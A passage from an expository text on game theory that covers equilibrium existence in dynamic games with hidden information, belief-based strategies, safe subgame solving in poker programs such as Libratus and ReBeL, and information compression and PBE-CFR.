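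A public coin toss before the referees decide solves the problem. In a tie, both referees name C after heads and D after tails. Each punter then gets 0 on average without an injection and has no reason to take one. The coin averages the payoffs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to (0, 0), which is the value the payoffs approach as s shrinks to 0.

Robson, Harris and Reny (1995), in *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Continuous Games with Almost Perfect Information*, start from a simpler counterexample and prove that public randomisation restores the existence of equilibrium in a large class of games. In these games, players see all past moves, choose simultaneously at each stage and have continuous payoffs. They argue that public randomisation is the smallest robust extension of subgame-perfect equilibrium that guarantees existence in these games. He and Sun (2020), in *Dynamic games with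 (almost) perfect information*, describe the 1995 counterexample as having two stages with two players in each, only one of whom has a continuous choice.

Random events within the game can sometimes replace the coin. He and Sun adapt an example by Luttmer and Mariotti in which players move one at a time. The first two players choose a₁ and a₂ between 0 and 1. Chance then draws a number x uniformly from the interval between −(2 − a₁ − a₂) and 2 − a₁ − a₂. Later play gives them payoffs of 2a₁ and a₂ if x is negative, and a₁ and 2a₂ if x is positive. On average they get 1.5a₁ and 1.5a₂, so both want to choose numbers close to 1.

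If both choose 1, x is certain to be 0. The later players then have several equilibria, including ones that give the first two players payoffs of (2, 1) and (1, 2). In every equilibrium, at least one of the first two players gets no more than 1. That player could get almost 1.5 by choosing slightly less than 1, so the game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Now suppose the interval extends slightly further in each direction, and the later players treat any x very close to 0 as if it were 0. If the first two players both choose 1, the later players can use the equilibrium worth (2, 1) when x is negative and the one worth (1, 2) when it is positive. The average is (1.5, 1.5), and neither of the first two gains by choosing less. He and Sun prove more generally that an equilibrium exists without a coin if every stage where several players move also includes a random draw in which no single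 outcome has positive probability.

Barelli and Duggan (2021), in *Subgame-perfect equilibrium in games with almost perfect information*, reach a similar existence result by first allowing the coin and then removing it. When chance moves in this way, they can convert any equilibrium that uses public signals into one that gives the same expected payoffs without them. Later players use the game's random events instead of the signals.

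### Why a public coin does not help Alice and Bob

The referees need a coin because they must randomise together. Bob acts alone, so he can already choose his options with any probabilities he likes. But he must use different probabilities after Alice's two actions, and a belief-based strategy makes him use the same ones.

Suppose Bob sees a coin toss after Alice acts. He might choose his first option with probability 0.2 after heads and 0.4 after tails. Alice doesn't know the result when she acts, so only the average, 0.3, matters to her. The belief is the same after both of her actions, so the average is the same too and cannot equal both 1/3 − ε and 1/3 + ε.

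Tossing the coin before Alice acts doesn't help either. Whether it lands heads or tails, Alice and Bob then face the original game, and Bob must still reply in the same way to both of her actions.

A device that tossed a differently weighted coin after each of Alice's two actions would work, but only by restoring the information that belief-based strategies leave out. Bob already has that information because he saw what Alice did, so the remedy is to let his strategy use more of the past. *Information Compression in Dynamic Games* (2024) studies how much of the past players need to keep.

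## Zero-sum games and solving one part at a time

Alice and Bob's game is zero-sum, since Bob loses whatever Alice gains. It has no belief-based equilibrium, but working backwards from beliefs still gives its value, which is the most Alice can guarantee herself and the least Bob can hold her to. The same calculation gives a strategy for Alice but not for Bob.

### What beliefs settle

In stage one, Alice earns the bonus ε if she keeps her state instead of reversing it. In stage two, Bob loses 2 if he chooses Left and the state is now 1, and 1 if he chooses Right and the state is now −1.

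If Bob thinks the state is 1 with probability q, he expects to pay 2q for Left and 1 − q for Right. Stage two is therefore worth min(2q, 1 − q) to Alice. Let a be the probability that she keeps a state of 1, and b the probability that she keeps a state of −1. Her expected total is then

ε(a + b)/2 + min(a, b/2) + min(1 − b, (1 − a)/2).

The first term is the bonus. The others are the value of stage two after she keeps the state and after she reverses it, each weighted by its probability. For ε up to 1/3, Alice does best with a = 1/3 and b = 2/3, which earns 2/3 + ε/2. (With a larger bonus she always keeps the state and earns 1/2 + ε.)

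Bob's belief is then q = 1/3 whichever action he sees. Left and Right both give him an expected loss of 2/3, so any reply satisfies the calculation. But if he always chose Left, Alice could make the state 1 every time and earn 2 + ε/2. Even if he used the best single mix of Left and Right after both of her actions, she could earn 2/3 + 5ε/6. Bob can hold her to the value of the game only by using a different mix after each action, as in the game's only equilibrium.

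Suppose he chooses Left with probability β. Alice gets 2β if the state is 1 and 1 − β if it is −1. At q = 1/3 these average to 2/3 for every β, so β doesn't affect the value of stage two. But it does affect how much Alice gets in each state, and therefore which state she wants to bring about in stage one.

The value is easier to find in a zero-sum game because all equilibria have the same value, so it doesn't matter which one we choose for a later stage. The value also doesn't jump as beliefs change, unlike the continuation values in the channel game. *Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Kartik and Nayyar, 2019) proves that working backwards from common beliefs gives the value of any finite zero-sum game in a very general model, provided the value exists. If it doesn't, the method gives bounds on what each player can guarantee. When one player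 knows everything the other knows and also sees the state, the value always exists, and the method yields both the value and an equilibrium strategy for the better-informed player, but no equilibrium strategy for the other player.

### A dual game for the uninformed player

Bob can find his strategy by tracking payoffs instead of beliefs. For each state in which Alice might have started, he sets a limit on her total payoff and then plays so that she never exceeds it.

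To find the right limits, we repeat the value calculation for other starting odds. If the state starts as 1 with probability p, the value is 2/3 + 2ε − 3εp for any p between 1/3 and 2/3. Extending this line to p = 1 gives a limit of 2/3 − ε if Alice starts with 1, and extending it to p = 0 gives a limit of 2/3 + 2ε if she starts with −1. At even odds, the average of the two limits is the value, 2/3 + ε/2.

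After stage one, Bob subtracts any bonus he has paid. If Alice kept her state, for example, he must satisfy

2β ≤ 2/3 − 2ε and 1 − β ≤ 2/3 + ε.

Only β = 1/3 − ε does so. If she reversed the state, the limits swap, because a state that is now 1 must have started as −1.

| Alice's action | Limit left if the state is now 1 | Limit left if it is now −1 | Bob's probability of Left |
|---|---|---|---|
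| Keep | 2/3 − 2ε | 2/3 + ε | 1/3 − ε |
| Reverse | 2/3 + 2ε | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |

The belief is 1/3 in both rows, but the limits differ, and these limits completely determine Bob's reply. This also proves that Alice can earn at most 2/3 + ε/2.

Bernard De Meyer introduced the general method in 1996, and Dinah Rosenberg developed it further. In De Meyer's dual game, the informed player chooses the starting state but pays a price for it, and the prices serve as Bob's limits. *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games* (2017) shows that, for any starting odds, there are prices at which the uninformed player's best strategy in the dual game is also best in the original game. The uninformed player needs to remember only a list of numbers, one per state, and update it during play. In 2005, De Meyer and Marino used duality to construct optimal strategies for both players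 when each has independent private information. *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information* (Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton, 2014) extended the construction to correlated information.

### Solving the rest of a poker hand

People who write game-playing programs ran into the same problem. A chess program can analyse the current position without information about how the players reached it. In poker, the best way to play the rest of a hand depends on what cards the opponent is likely to hold, and that depends on how the opponent has been playing.

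Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many to solve in advance. Programmers therefore compute a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and improve it during play by solving the rest of the current hand, called a subgame, in more detail. The obvious method, known as unsafe subgame solving, assumes that both players have followed the blueprint so far. This assumption fixes each player's beliefs about the other's cards, and the program looks for an equilibrium of the subgame given those beliefs.

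Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a coin-toss game to show what can go wrong. A fair coin is tossed, and only player 1 sees the result. Player 1 can sell the coin, which earns 0.5 after heads and −0.5 after tails, or play on. If player 1 plays on, player 2 guesses how the coin landed. Player 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and gains 1 if it is wrong. Player 2 can also forfeit instead of guessing, in which case player 1 gains 1.

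Player 2 should guess heads with probability 1/4 and tails with probability 3/4. Playing on then earns player 1 as much as selling: 0.5 after heads and −0.5 after tails, or 0 on average. If the two selling prices were swapped, the best probabilities would be swapped too. The best probabilities therefore depend on the selling prices, even though player 2 guesses only after player 1 has decided not to sell.

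In the blueprint, player 1 plays on with probability 3/4 after heads and 1/2 after tails. Given that player 1 has played on, the chance of heads is 0.375/0.625 = 0.6, so unsafe solving has player 2 always guess heads. An opponent who knows this will sell after heads and play on after tails, averaging (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. The extra computation has made player 2's strategy worse, because the same opponent could average only 0.5 against the blueprint, in which player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeits.

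A better blueprint might not help. If player 1 used an equilibrium strategy that sometimes played on, heads and tails would be equally likely afterwards, and player 2 would expect 0 from either guess. Solving the subgame could then return any mix of guesses, just as Karl may answer an even mix with Rock in hidden rock-paper-scissors.

### Making subgame solving safe

*Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) introduced the first safe method. For each hand the opponent might hold at the start of the subgame, the program computes the most the opponent could earn against the blueprint. The new strategy must not let the opponent earn more than this with any hand. Burch and colleagues prove that the new strategy, combined with the blueprint elsewhere, is no more exploitable than the blueprint. Exploitability is how much more an opponent who knows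 the strategy can win against it than against an equilibrium strategy.

To enforce the limits, the program adds a choice at the start of the subgame. With each possible hand, the opponent may continue or stop and collect the recorded amount. If the new strategy let the opponent win too much with some hand, the opponent would continue with that hand, so no equilibrium of the enlarged game includes such a strategy. Like Bob's limits, these limits concern what each type of opponent could secure, but they come from a blueprint, which may be poor, rather than from the value of the game.

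In the coin-toss game, playing on against the blueprint earns player 1 at most 0 after heads and 0.5 after tails. If player 2 never forfeits, these limits allow it to guess heads with any probability from 1/2 to 3/4. They also allow the blueprint itself, which includes forfeits, so safe solving is not guaranteed to improve on it. A variant called Maxmargin maximizes the smallest improvement over the limits, which here has player 2 guess heads with probability 5/8.

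| Player 2's strategy | Most that player 1 can average |
|---|---|
| Always guess heads (unsafe solving) | 0.75 |
| Blueprint | 0.5 |
| Guess heads with probability 5/8 (Maxmargin) | 0.375 |
| Always guess tails | 0.25 |
| Guess heads with probability 1/4 (equilibrium) | 0 |

The limits rule out the best strategy because that strategy lets player 1 earn 0.5 by playing on after heads, where the limit is 0. Allowing that payoff would do no harm, since player 1 can get 0.5 by selling anyway. Brown and Sandholm therefore raise the limit when the opponent has passed up a better option. After heads, it can rise to 0.5, so the best strategy is no longer ruled out.

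A program that solves several subgames separately must limit the combined size of such allowances. Suppose chance sends player 1 to one of two identical guessing games, and selling would earn 0.5 more than playing on. If the program changes its strategy in only one game, it can raise the limit there by 1. If it changes both, the two increases must add up to no more than 1, or player 1 could earn more by playing on than by selling. Brown and Sandholm used their methods in Libratus, the first program to defeat top humans at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

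### ReBeL

Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, tried to make poker more like chess. They imagine a card game in which the players cannot see their own cards but a referee can. On each turn, a player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card, and the referee draws an action using the probabilities for the player's actual card. Everyone can then update their common belief about the cards by Bayes' rule, and nobody has private information. The position, which they call a public belief state, consists of the public record and the common belief. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example from a poker game with three cards. After the first player checks, the public belief state consists of the word "check" and two lists of three probabilities, one list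 for each player's card.

Their program, ReBeL, learned the values of these states by playing against itself. But in a real game opponents don't announce their strategies, so the old problem returns. Their example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double if either player chooses Scissors. In equilibrium both players choose Rock and Paper with probability 0.4 each and Scissors with probability 0.2. Suppose the program moves second and computes the first player's probabilities as 0.4001, 0.3999 and 0.2. Paper is then a best reply, but if the program always plays it, an opponent who knows this will choose Scissors.

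ReBeL avoids this by stopping its search at a random round and using both the beliefs and its own strategy from that round. The search adjusts both players' strategies over many rounds. The strategies in any one round may be far from equilibrium, but their average across rounds approaches it. ReBeL may always play Rock in one game and always play Paper in another, but an opponent who doesn't know which round it picked faces the average strategy. This method provably approximates a Nash equilibrium if the learned values are accurate.

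ReBeL won 0.165 big blinds (a big blind is a compulsory bet) per hand over 7,500 hands against Dong Kim, a leading professional, with a standard error of 0.069. The proofs cover only two-player zero-sum games. The method also becomes impractical when the number of possible hidden situations is very large, because the networks need a probability for each one.

### Making the equilibrium unique

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023) explain in *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* why an equilibrium of the game with announcements may not be an equilibrium of the original game. In the original game, the first player could secretly switch strategy to punish a careless reply, but announcements would make the switch public, so the second player can use any best reply without risk. They prove that the resulting strategy can be as exploitable as any strategy in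 the game. Teams don't have this problem, because no member wants to punish another.

Their remedy is to penalise each player slightly for departing from a reference strategy, such as choosing every action with equal probability. If the reference strategy gives every action some chance, even a tiny penalty leaves exactly one equilibrium in every subgame, so there are no ties to break. An equilibrium of the game with announcements then corresponds to the equilibrium of the original game with the same penalties. Without the penalties, the exploitability of these strategies is at most

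α × T × |log δ|,

where α is the weight of the penalty, T is the number of moves and δ is the smallest probability in the reference strategy.

We can see how this works with Alice and Bob. If the reference strategy chooses both actions with equal probability, Bob's best reply to a belief q is to choose Left with probability

1 / (1 + exp((3q − 1)/α)).

His reply now changes smoothly with q. Suppose ε = 0.1 and α = 0.01. In equilibrium, if Alice keeps her state, Bob's belief is about 0.3374 and he chooses Left with probability 0.23; if she reverses it, his belief is about 0.3342 and he chooses Left with probability 0.43. To two decimal places, these are the probabilities of Left he needs in the original game. The penalty makes the two beliefs slightly different, so Bob can respond differently to Alice's two actions even when his strategy depends only on his belief. The bound on exploitability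 is 0.01 × 2 × 0.69, or about 0.014.

As α shrinks towards zero, the beliefs converge but Bob's replies remain different. The limit is the original game's equilibrium, which is not belief-based. When α is small, the belief must also be very precise, since an error of 0.003 is enough to make Bob use the wrong reply.

Sokota and colleagues tested the idea on rock-paper-scissors with double stakes and on a very small version of poker. In rock-paper-scissors, the second player's strategy remained highly exploitable without a penalty. A fixed penalty made the strategy less exploitable, and gradually lowering the penalty reduced its exploitability to zero.

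### Methods in 2025 and 2026

Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) point out in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* that, in safe subgame solving, the enlarged game with the extra choice usually has infinitely many equilibria. All have the same value in the enlarged game, but some are much more exploitable than others in the full game. For instance, if the opponent prefers to stop with every hand, the program loses nothing in the enlarged game by planning to play badly if the opponent continues.

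They borrow a remedy from sequential equilibrium and suppose that the opponent sometimes continues by mistake. The probabilities of these mistakes come from the blueprint, and the program uses the resulting beliefs only to choose among strategies that are safe whether or not the beliefs are right. In tests on three small games, the method never made the strategy more exploitable and sometimes cut its exploitability by more than half. The method cannot recover a good strategy if the limits exclude it, as they do in the coin-toss game.

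Later in the year, *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) adapted safe solving to neural networks, so that a program no longer has to list every position in the subgame. In Battleship, a program that trained further during play won over 80% of its games against the blueprint. But in the large games tested, the unsafe method often did better than the safe one. The paper suggests that the safe method may learn more slowly because it scales down each update when the opponent is unlikely to continue. It also proves that penalties like those of Sokota and colleagues keep the new strategy close to the blueprint, even with the unsafe method. The distance between the two strategies is at most proportional to the blueprint's exploitability divided by the weight of the penalty. This limits the damage only within the subgame, so the full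 strategy can still become more exploitable.

Other strong programs do not use public belief states. In Fog of War chess, players see only part of the board, and there may be far too many positions consistent with what both players know to list them all. Zhang and Sandholm (2025) built Obscuro, the first superhuman program for this game, and described it in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*. Obscuro searches without working out all the common knowledge. According to Kubíček and colleagues, it solves its subgames with both the original safe method and Maxmargin, then chooses between the results by a rule of thumb.

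*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, a superhuman program for Stratego, a game in which each player arranges 40 pieces whose identities are hidden from the opponent. Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars to train. One network chooses moves and another predicts the identities of the hidden pieces. Before each move, the program improves its strategy with one update step like those used in training, an approach set out in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (2023).

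In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a single network for a real-time strategy game by having it play against itself, with winning as the only reward. After a week of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

Beating human players doesn't show that a program's strategy is close to equilibrium, because an opponent who knew the strategy might still find a weakness. Nobody can compute exact exploitability for games this large.

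Researchers continue to work on exact methods for smaller games. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (2025) uses backward equations over probabilities of hidden histories to come as close to a solution as desired. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) notes that such methods preserve the value of the original game, but that extracting a strategy requires a separate construction for each player. One existing construction tracks sets of possibilities, but there is still no practical way to represent the values of those sets.

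## How much information strategies must keep

A player with a belief-based strategy remembers very little of the public past, but some games have no equilibrium in such strategies. If players remember everything, a finite game always has an equilibrium, but the strategies soon become too large to write down. Tang and colleagues describe a tension between compressing the players' information, guaranteeing that an equilibrium exists, and computing one by working backwards from the end of the game.

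| What players keep | Does every finite game have such an equilibrium? | Can we solve backwards, one stage at a time? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Yes | Not in general, because later beliefs depend on earlier strategies |
| The public record and a summary of their private information | Yes | Not in general, for the same reason |
| The common belief and a summary of their private information | No | Yes, if every stage has a solution |

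### Forgetting private information

Suppose two firms set prices every month. Each firm privately knows its own cost, which changes by chance, and everyone sees the prices. Once a firm knows its current cost, its old costs don't help it predict its future costs. They don't help it predict its rival either, because the rival never saw them and the two firms' costs are independent given the prices. The firm can therefore forget its old costs, as long as it remembers the prices.

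A strategy that uses the old costs has an equivalent that doesn't. Suppose the firm offers a discount with probability 0.8 if last month's cost was low and 0.2 if it was high. Suppose also that, given the prices so far and the current cost, last month's cost was low with probability 0.75. The firm can then offer a discount with probability

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

without looking at last month's cost. Neither firm's expected payoff changes.

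Tang and colleagues prove a similar result for teams whose members share their observations after a delay. They imagine that each team has a coordinator who tells each member what to do for every possible private observation. If the delay is one stage, the coordinator needs only the public record and the team's last shared state. With a longer delay, the coordinator must also remember part of the recent instructions, because interpreting a member's action requires knowing the instruction behind it. For example, if a member can be in ten states and the delay is two stages, an instruction is a table with 100 entries, one for each pair of previous and current states. Once the coordinator learns the previous state, only the ten entries for that state still matter.

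### Why an equilibrium exists

Tang and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists in strategies that compress only private information. The usual proof doesn't cover such strategies because it requires players to remember their past actions. For example, suppose a player chooses Left or Right twice. The choices always match if the player picks at random between the plans "Left twice" and "Right twice", but only half the time if the player forgets the first choice and tosses a new coin for the second.

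*Information Compression in Dynamic Games* gives a general proof that deals with each possible memory separately:

1. Require players to give every action at least a small probability δ, whatever they remember. Bayes' rule then always applies.
2. Fix the other players' strategies and work backwards to find what each action is worth to a player with each possible memory.
3. For each memory, find all the best ways to randomise. Any mixture of two of them is also best.
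4. Use Kakutani's theorem to find an equilibrium of this restricted game, and let δ shrink to zero.

In the limit, each player has a best reply among the strategies that use only the summary. This reply is also best among all strategies, because the details the summary omits would not have helped.

The proof works because the possible memories are the same whatever strategies the players use. A firm remembers the prices and its current cost, so its strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each memory and action. These lists form a closed and convex set. The set of belief-based profiles is neither closed nor convex, because each profile determines which records the players must treat alike.

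### Mutually and unilaterally sufficient information

The same paper defines two conditions on what players may forget. The first takes the other players' strategies as fixed. A summary of a player's information is then enough for the player's decisions if, given the summary and the player's action, the rest of that information doesn't change the expected current payoff or the probabilities of the next summary.

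The players' summaries are mutually sufficient if each player's summary is enough whenever all the others use only their own summaries. One player's summary K is unilaterally sufficient if

P(state, everyone's information | K) = F(own information | K) × G(state, others' information | K),

where F depends only on the player's own strategy and G only on the others' strategies. Such a summary is enough however the others play, and the details it omits reveal nothing more about how they play. If every player's summary is unilaterally sufficient, the summaries are also mutually sufficient.

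In the pricing example, the price record and a firm's current cost are unilaterally sufficient. In the games of Nayyar and colleagues, the common belief and each player's private information are mutually sufficient but not always unilaterally sufficient.

In a story based on one of the paper's examples, a builder can cut a corner, which gives the builder 1 and the customer −1. The customer sees what the builder did and then posts a review. A good review gives the builder 1, a bad one gives the builder −1, and neither affects the customer's payoff. If the customer forgets what the builder did, the review can't depend on it, so the builder cuts the corner and the customer ends up with −1.

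A customer who remembers can post a good review only for good work. The builder then earns 0 + 1 = 1 from good work and 1 − 1 = 0 from cutting the corner, so the builder does good work and the customer gets 0. This is also an equilibrium, but a forgetful customer can't achieve it. Forgetting the builder's action is consistent with mutual sufficiency, because the action no longer affects the customer's decision, but it violates unilateral sufficiency, because the probability of the forgotten action depends on the builder's strategy.

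| Guarantee for finite games | Mutually sufficient | Unilaterally sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| A BNE exists in strategies that use only the summaries | Yes | Yes |
| A sequential equilibrium exists in such strategies | Yes | Yes |
| They can achieve all BNE payoffs | Not always | Yes |
| They can achieve all sequential equilibrium payoffs | Not always | Yes |
| They can achieve all weak PBE payoffs | Not always | Not always |

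The proof that unilaterally sufficient summaries preserve payoffs replaces one player's strategy at a time with an average, like the 0.65 in the pricing example. F doesn't depend on the other players' strategies, so the average remains correct even if another player deviates. The replacement therefore gives nobody a new reason to deviate.

### Payoffs that rest on strange beliefs

Under weak PBE, the loosest version of PBE, players can hold any beliefs after events that never occur under the equilibrium strategies. *Information Compression in Dynamic Games* shows how a player can then use irrelevant information to make a threat credible.

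We can describe the example as a game between a guard and a thief. The guard privately tosses a coin, which doesn't affect any payoff. The thief is equally likely to be left-handed or right-handed, and the guard doesn't know which. The thief first decides whether to set off an alarm, which raises the thief's payoff by 0.2 and lowers the guard's payoff by 1. Both then simultaneously choose Left, Middle or Right. The thief loses 1 if their choices match. The guard gets 1 for choosing Middle or the side of the thief's stronger hand, and 0 otherwise.

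The guard can deter the thief by choosing each option with probability 1/3 after an alarm, since the thief would then expect 0.2 − 1/3 = −0.13. If the guard never chose one of the options, the thief could choose that option and keep the 0.2. But Middle always earns the guard 1. The guard is therefore willing to choose Left only if certain that the thief is left-handed, and Right only if certain that the thief is right-handed, so no single belief makes the guard willing to choose all three.

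The coin avoids this problem. If the thief never sets off the alarm, weak PBE lets the guard believe anything after hearing it. After heads, the guard can be certain that the thief is left-handed and choose Left with probability 2/3 and Middle with probability 1/3. After tails, the guard can be certain that the thief is right-handed and choose Right with probability 2/3 and Middle with probability 1/3. The thief can't see the coin, so he faces each option with probability 1/3. He therefore doesn't set off the alarm, and the guard earns 1.

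A unilaterally sufficient summary can leave out the coin, because the coin has nothing to do with the thief. When strategies can't depend on the coin, the thief sets off the alarm in every weak PBE, and the guard's total payoff is at most 0. Sequential equilibrium also rules out the original threat, because it requires the guard to hold the same belief about the thief after heads and tails. The payoffs lost by leaving out the coin therefore depend on beliefs that are hard to defend.

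### Remembering what no longer matters

Alice and Bob's game shows why players may need to remember facts that no longer affect payoffs. Bob has the same belief about the state whatever Alice did, but he must still reply differently to her two actions, or she would no longer be willing to randomise.

Letting Bob also remember the last few public actions doesn't help. Tang and colleagues point out that we can insert empty stages between Alice's move and Bob's. With enough of them, Alice's action drops out of any memory of fixed length.

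Bob has a good reason to use different probabilities in two situations that look the same to him, even though Left and Right are equally good for him in both. Any other probabilities would let Alice win more. Karl mixes evenly in hidden rock-paper-scissors for the same reason. Bob's choice may still seem implausible. Players' behaviour would be simpler to describe and predict if they ignored how they reached a situation, but this game has no belief-based equilibrium.

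The objection is stronger in the builder's game, which also has an equilibrium with a forgetful customer. The customer gains nothing by reviewing honestly. If customers took even slight satisfaction in honest reviews, only the equilibrium with good work would remain, while if they slightly preferred to give everyone a good review, only the one in which the builder cuts a corner would. Which equilibrium is more plausible therefore depends on motives that the stated payoffs leave out, and not on simplicity alone.

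The common belief is a summary that depends on the players' strategies. In 2024, it was still an open problem whether any such summary could guarantee that an equilibrium exists or preserve all equilibrium payoffs.

### Solving the whole game at once

Some methods work on the whole game instead of dividing it into stages. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard algorithm for games such as poker, goes through the game many times. On each round, it calculates how much better or worse each action would have done than the current strategy, and adds this to a running total for that action. On the next round, it chooses actions in proportion to their totals, ignoring negative ones. In two-player zero-sum games, the strategy averaged over all rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium. The strategies depend on everything a player has seen, so a player can still respond differently to histories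 that lead to the same belief.

A Nash equilibrium may include threats that nobody would carry out. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, adapted CFR to look for a PBE instead. Their algorithm, PBE-CFR, works like this:

1. Start with equal probabilities for all the actions at each decision, and for all the histories that a player can't tell apart.
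2. Use the current beliefs to calculate the expected payoff of each action. Update the totals and the strategies as in CFR.
3. Update the beliefs. Use Bayes' rule in situations that the new strategies can produce. In other situations, give equal probability to the most plausible histories and zero to the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Then average the strategies and calculate the beliefs that go with the average.

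The plausibility ranking comes from a definition of PBE that Giacomo Bonanno proposed in 2011. A history stays equally plausible when a player takes an action that has positive probability under their strategy, and becomes less plausible when the player takes any other action. Suppose player 1 unexpectedly gives player 2 a move, and player 2's strategy is to choose d rather than e. If player 3 then acts without seeing player 2's choice, player 3 must believe it was d.

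Konicki and colleagues tested the algorithm on about 2,000 games based on the card game Goofspiel. In each round, chance draws a hidden event. Player 1 acts, player 2 sees the action and responds, and both receive rewards that depend on the event and the two actions. For each game, they measured the most a player could gain by changing a single action in any situation. The table gives the averages for games with four and five possible events, where final payoffs were on the order of 10.

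| Rounds of the algorithm | Four events | Five events |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0104 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| 2,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0097 |
| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0096 |

PBE-CFR usually took longer than CFR, but the times were of the same order of magnitude. The time per round is at most proportional to the number of possible histories multiplied by the square of the largest number of actions. The number of histories can grow exponentially with the number of stages, so the method doesn't avoid the extra computation that remembering everything requires.

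PBE-CFR was also used to help build simplified models of games too large to analyse directly. In a Goofspiel variant, these models were mostly better than those built with ordinary CFR. In a bargaining game, neither method was clearly better, perhaps because the models of that game contained little hidden information.

The paper states that PBE-CFR converges to a PBE in every two-player zero-sum game, but the truck example is a counterexample. The buyer of a machine with a warranty must hire a truck for 1 before deciding whether to buy. In the first round, the algorithm treats sound and faulty machines as equally likely, so hiring and buying both look like mistakes and it stops doing either. The strategy now never leads to a truck. Step 3 therefore puts the probability of a sound machine at 0.5 after hiring, although it is 0.75 before. As before, neither change gains anything by itself at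 these beliefs, so the strategy never changes again, even though hiring and buying together would gain 0.5. (To make this a two-player zero-sum game, we can add an opponent who does nothing and receives the opposite payoffs.)

The algorithm would find the right plan here if it kept the belief of 0.75 after the buyer hires the truck. The same problem limits the test results, which cover changes to only one action at a time. If beliefs are incoherent after a surprise, a player might gain much more by changing several actions.

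### How to check a stage-wise solution

The following procedure checks whether the equilibria found for each stage game together form an equilibrium of the full game. It uses the warranty game as an example.

1. **Write out one complete profile σ.** It must say what every player does after every public record and with any private information, including in situations that σ never produces. Suppose the seller insures sound machines with probability 0.9 and faulty ones with probability 0.3, and the buyer buys only with a warranty.
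2. **Work forwards to find the beliefs.** Apply Bayes' rule to σ after each public record. A machine is sound with probability 0.75 if it has a warranty and 0.125 if it doesn't. A finite game has finitely many public records, so we don't need to check every conceivable belief.
3. **Work backwards to find the continuation values.** Assume that everyone follows σ. The seller's continuation value is 3 with a warranty and 0 without one.
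4. **Test σ itself at every stage.** No type of any player should gain by choosing a different action, given these beliefs and values. This includes types that have probability zero under σ, because a player may have deviated earlier. The buyer passes. The seller fails, because σ earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 with a sound machine, but always taking out a warranty earns 2.
5. **If σ fails, change it and go back to step 2.** The old beliefs no longer apply. If we change the seller's rates to 1 and 0, the probabilities of a sound machine become 1 and 0, and the new profile passes every test.

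A profile that passes is a BNE of the full game. To show that it is also a PBE, we must check that beliefs after a surprise give zero probability to anything the rules of the game make impossible, and that players keep updating those beliefs by Bayes' rule. Konicki and colleagues provide separate algorithms to check optimal play, Bayes' rule and the plausibility ranking. Their test of optimal play changes only one action at a time, so it is reliable only if each player's beliefs are coherent from one decision to the next.

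A profile that fails step 4 may still be a BNE if the failure occurs in a situation that never arises. The buyer's threat to report the seller is an example. We can check by calculating the most each player could earn in the full game with any plan, holding the other players' strategies fixed. The profile is a BNE if and only if no player can earn more than σ gives them.

A computed σ rarely matches the stage equilibria exactly, and even a small difference can let a player gain a lot by deviating, because best replies can change abruptly. Measuring these gains directly is safer. If beliefs are coherent and no player can gain more than g by changing one action in any situation, then no player can gain more than T × g over T stages. For example, if g is 0.01, the total gain over three stages is at most 0.03.

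If no belief-based profile passes, the game may have no belief-based equilibrium. The next step is to let strategies depend on the full public record and solve all the stages together.
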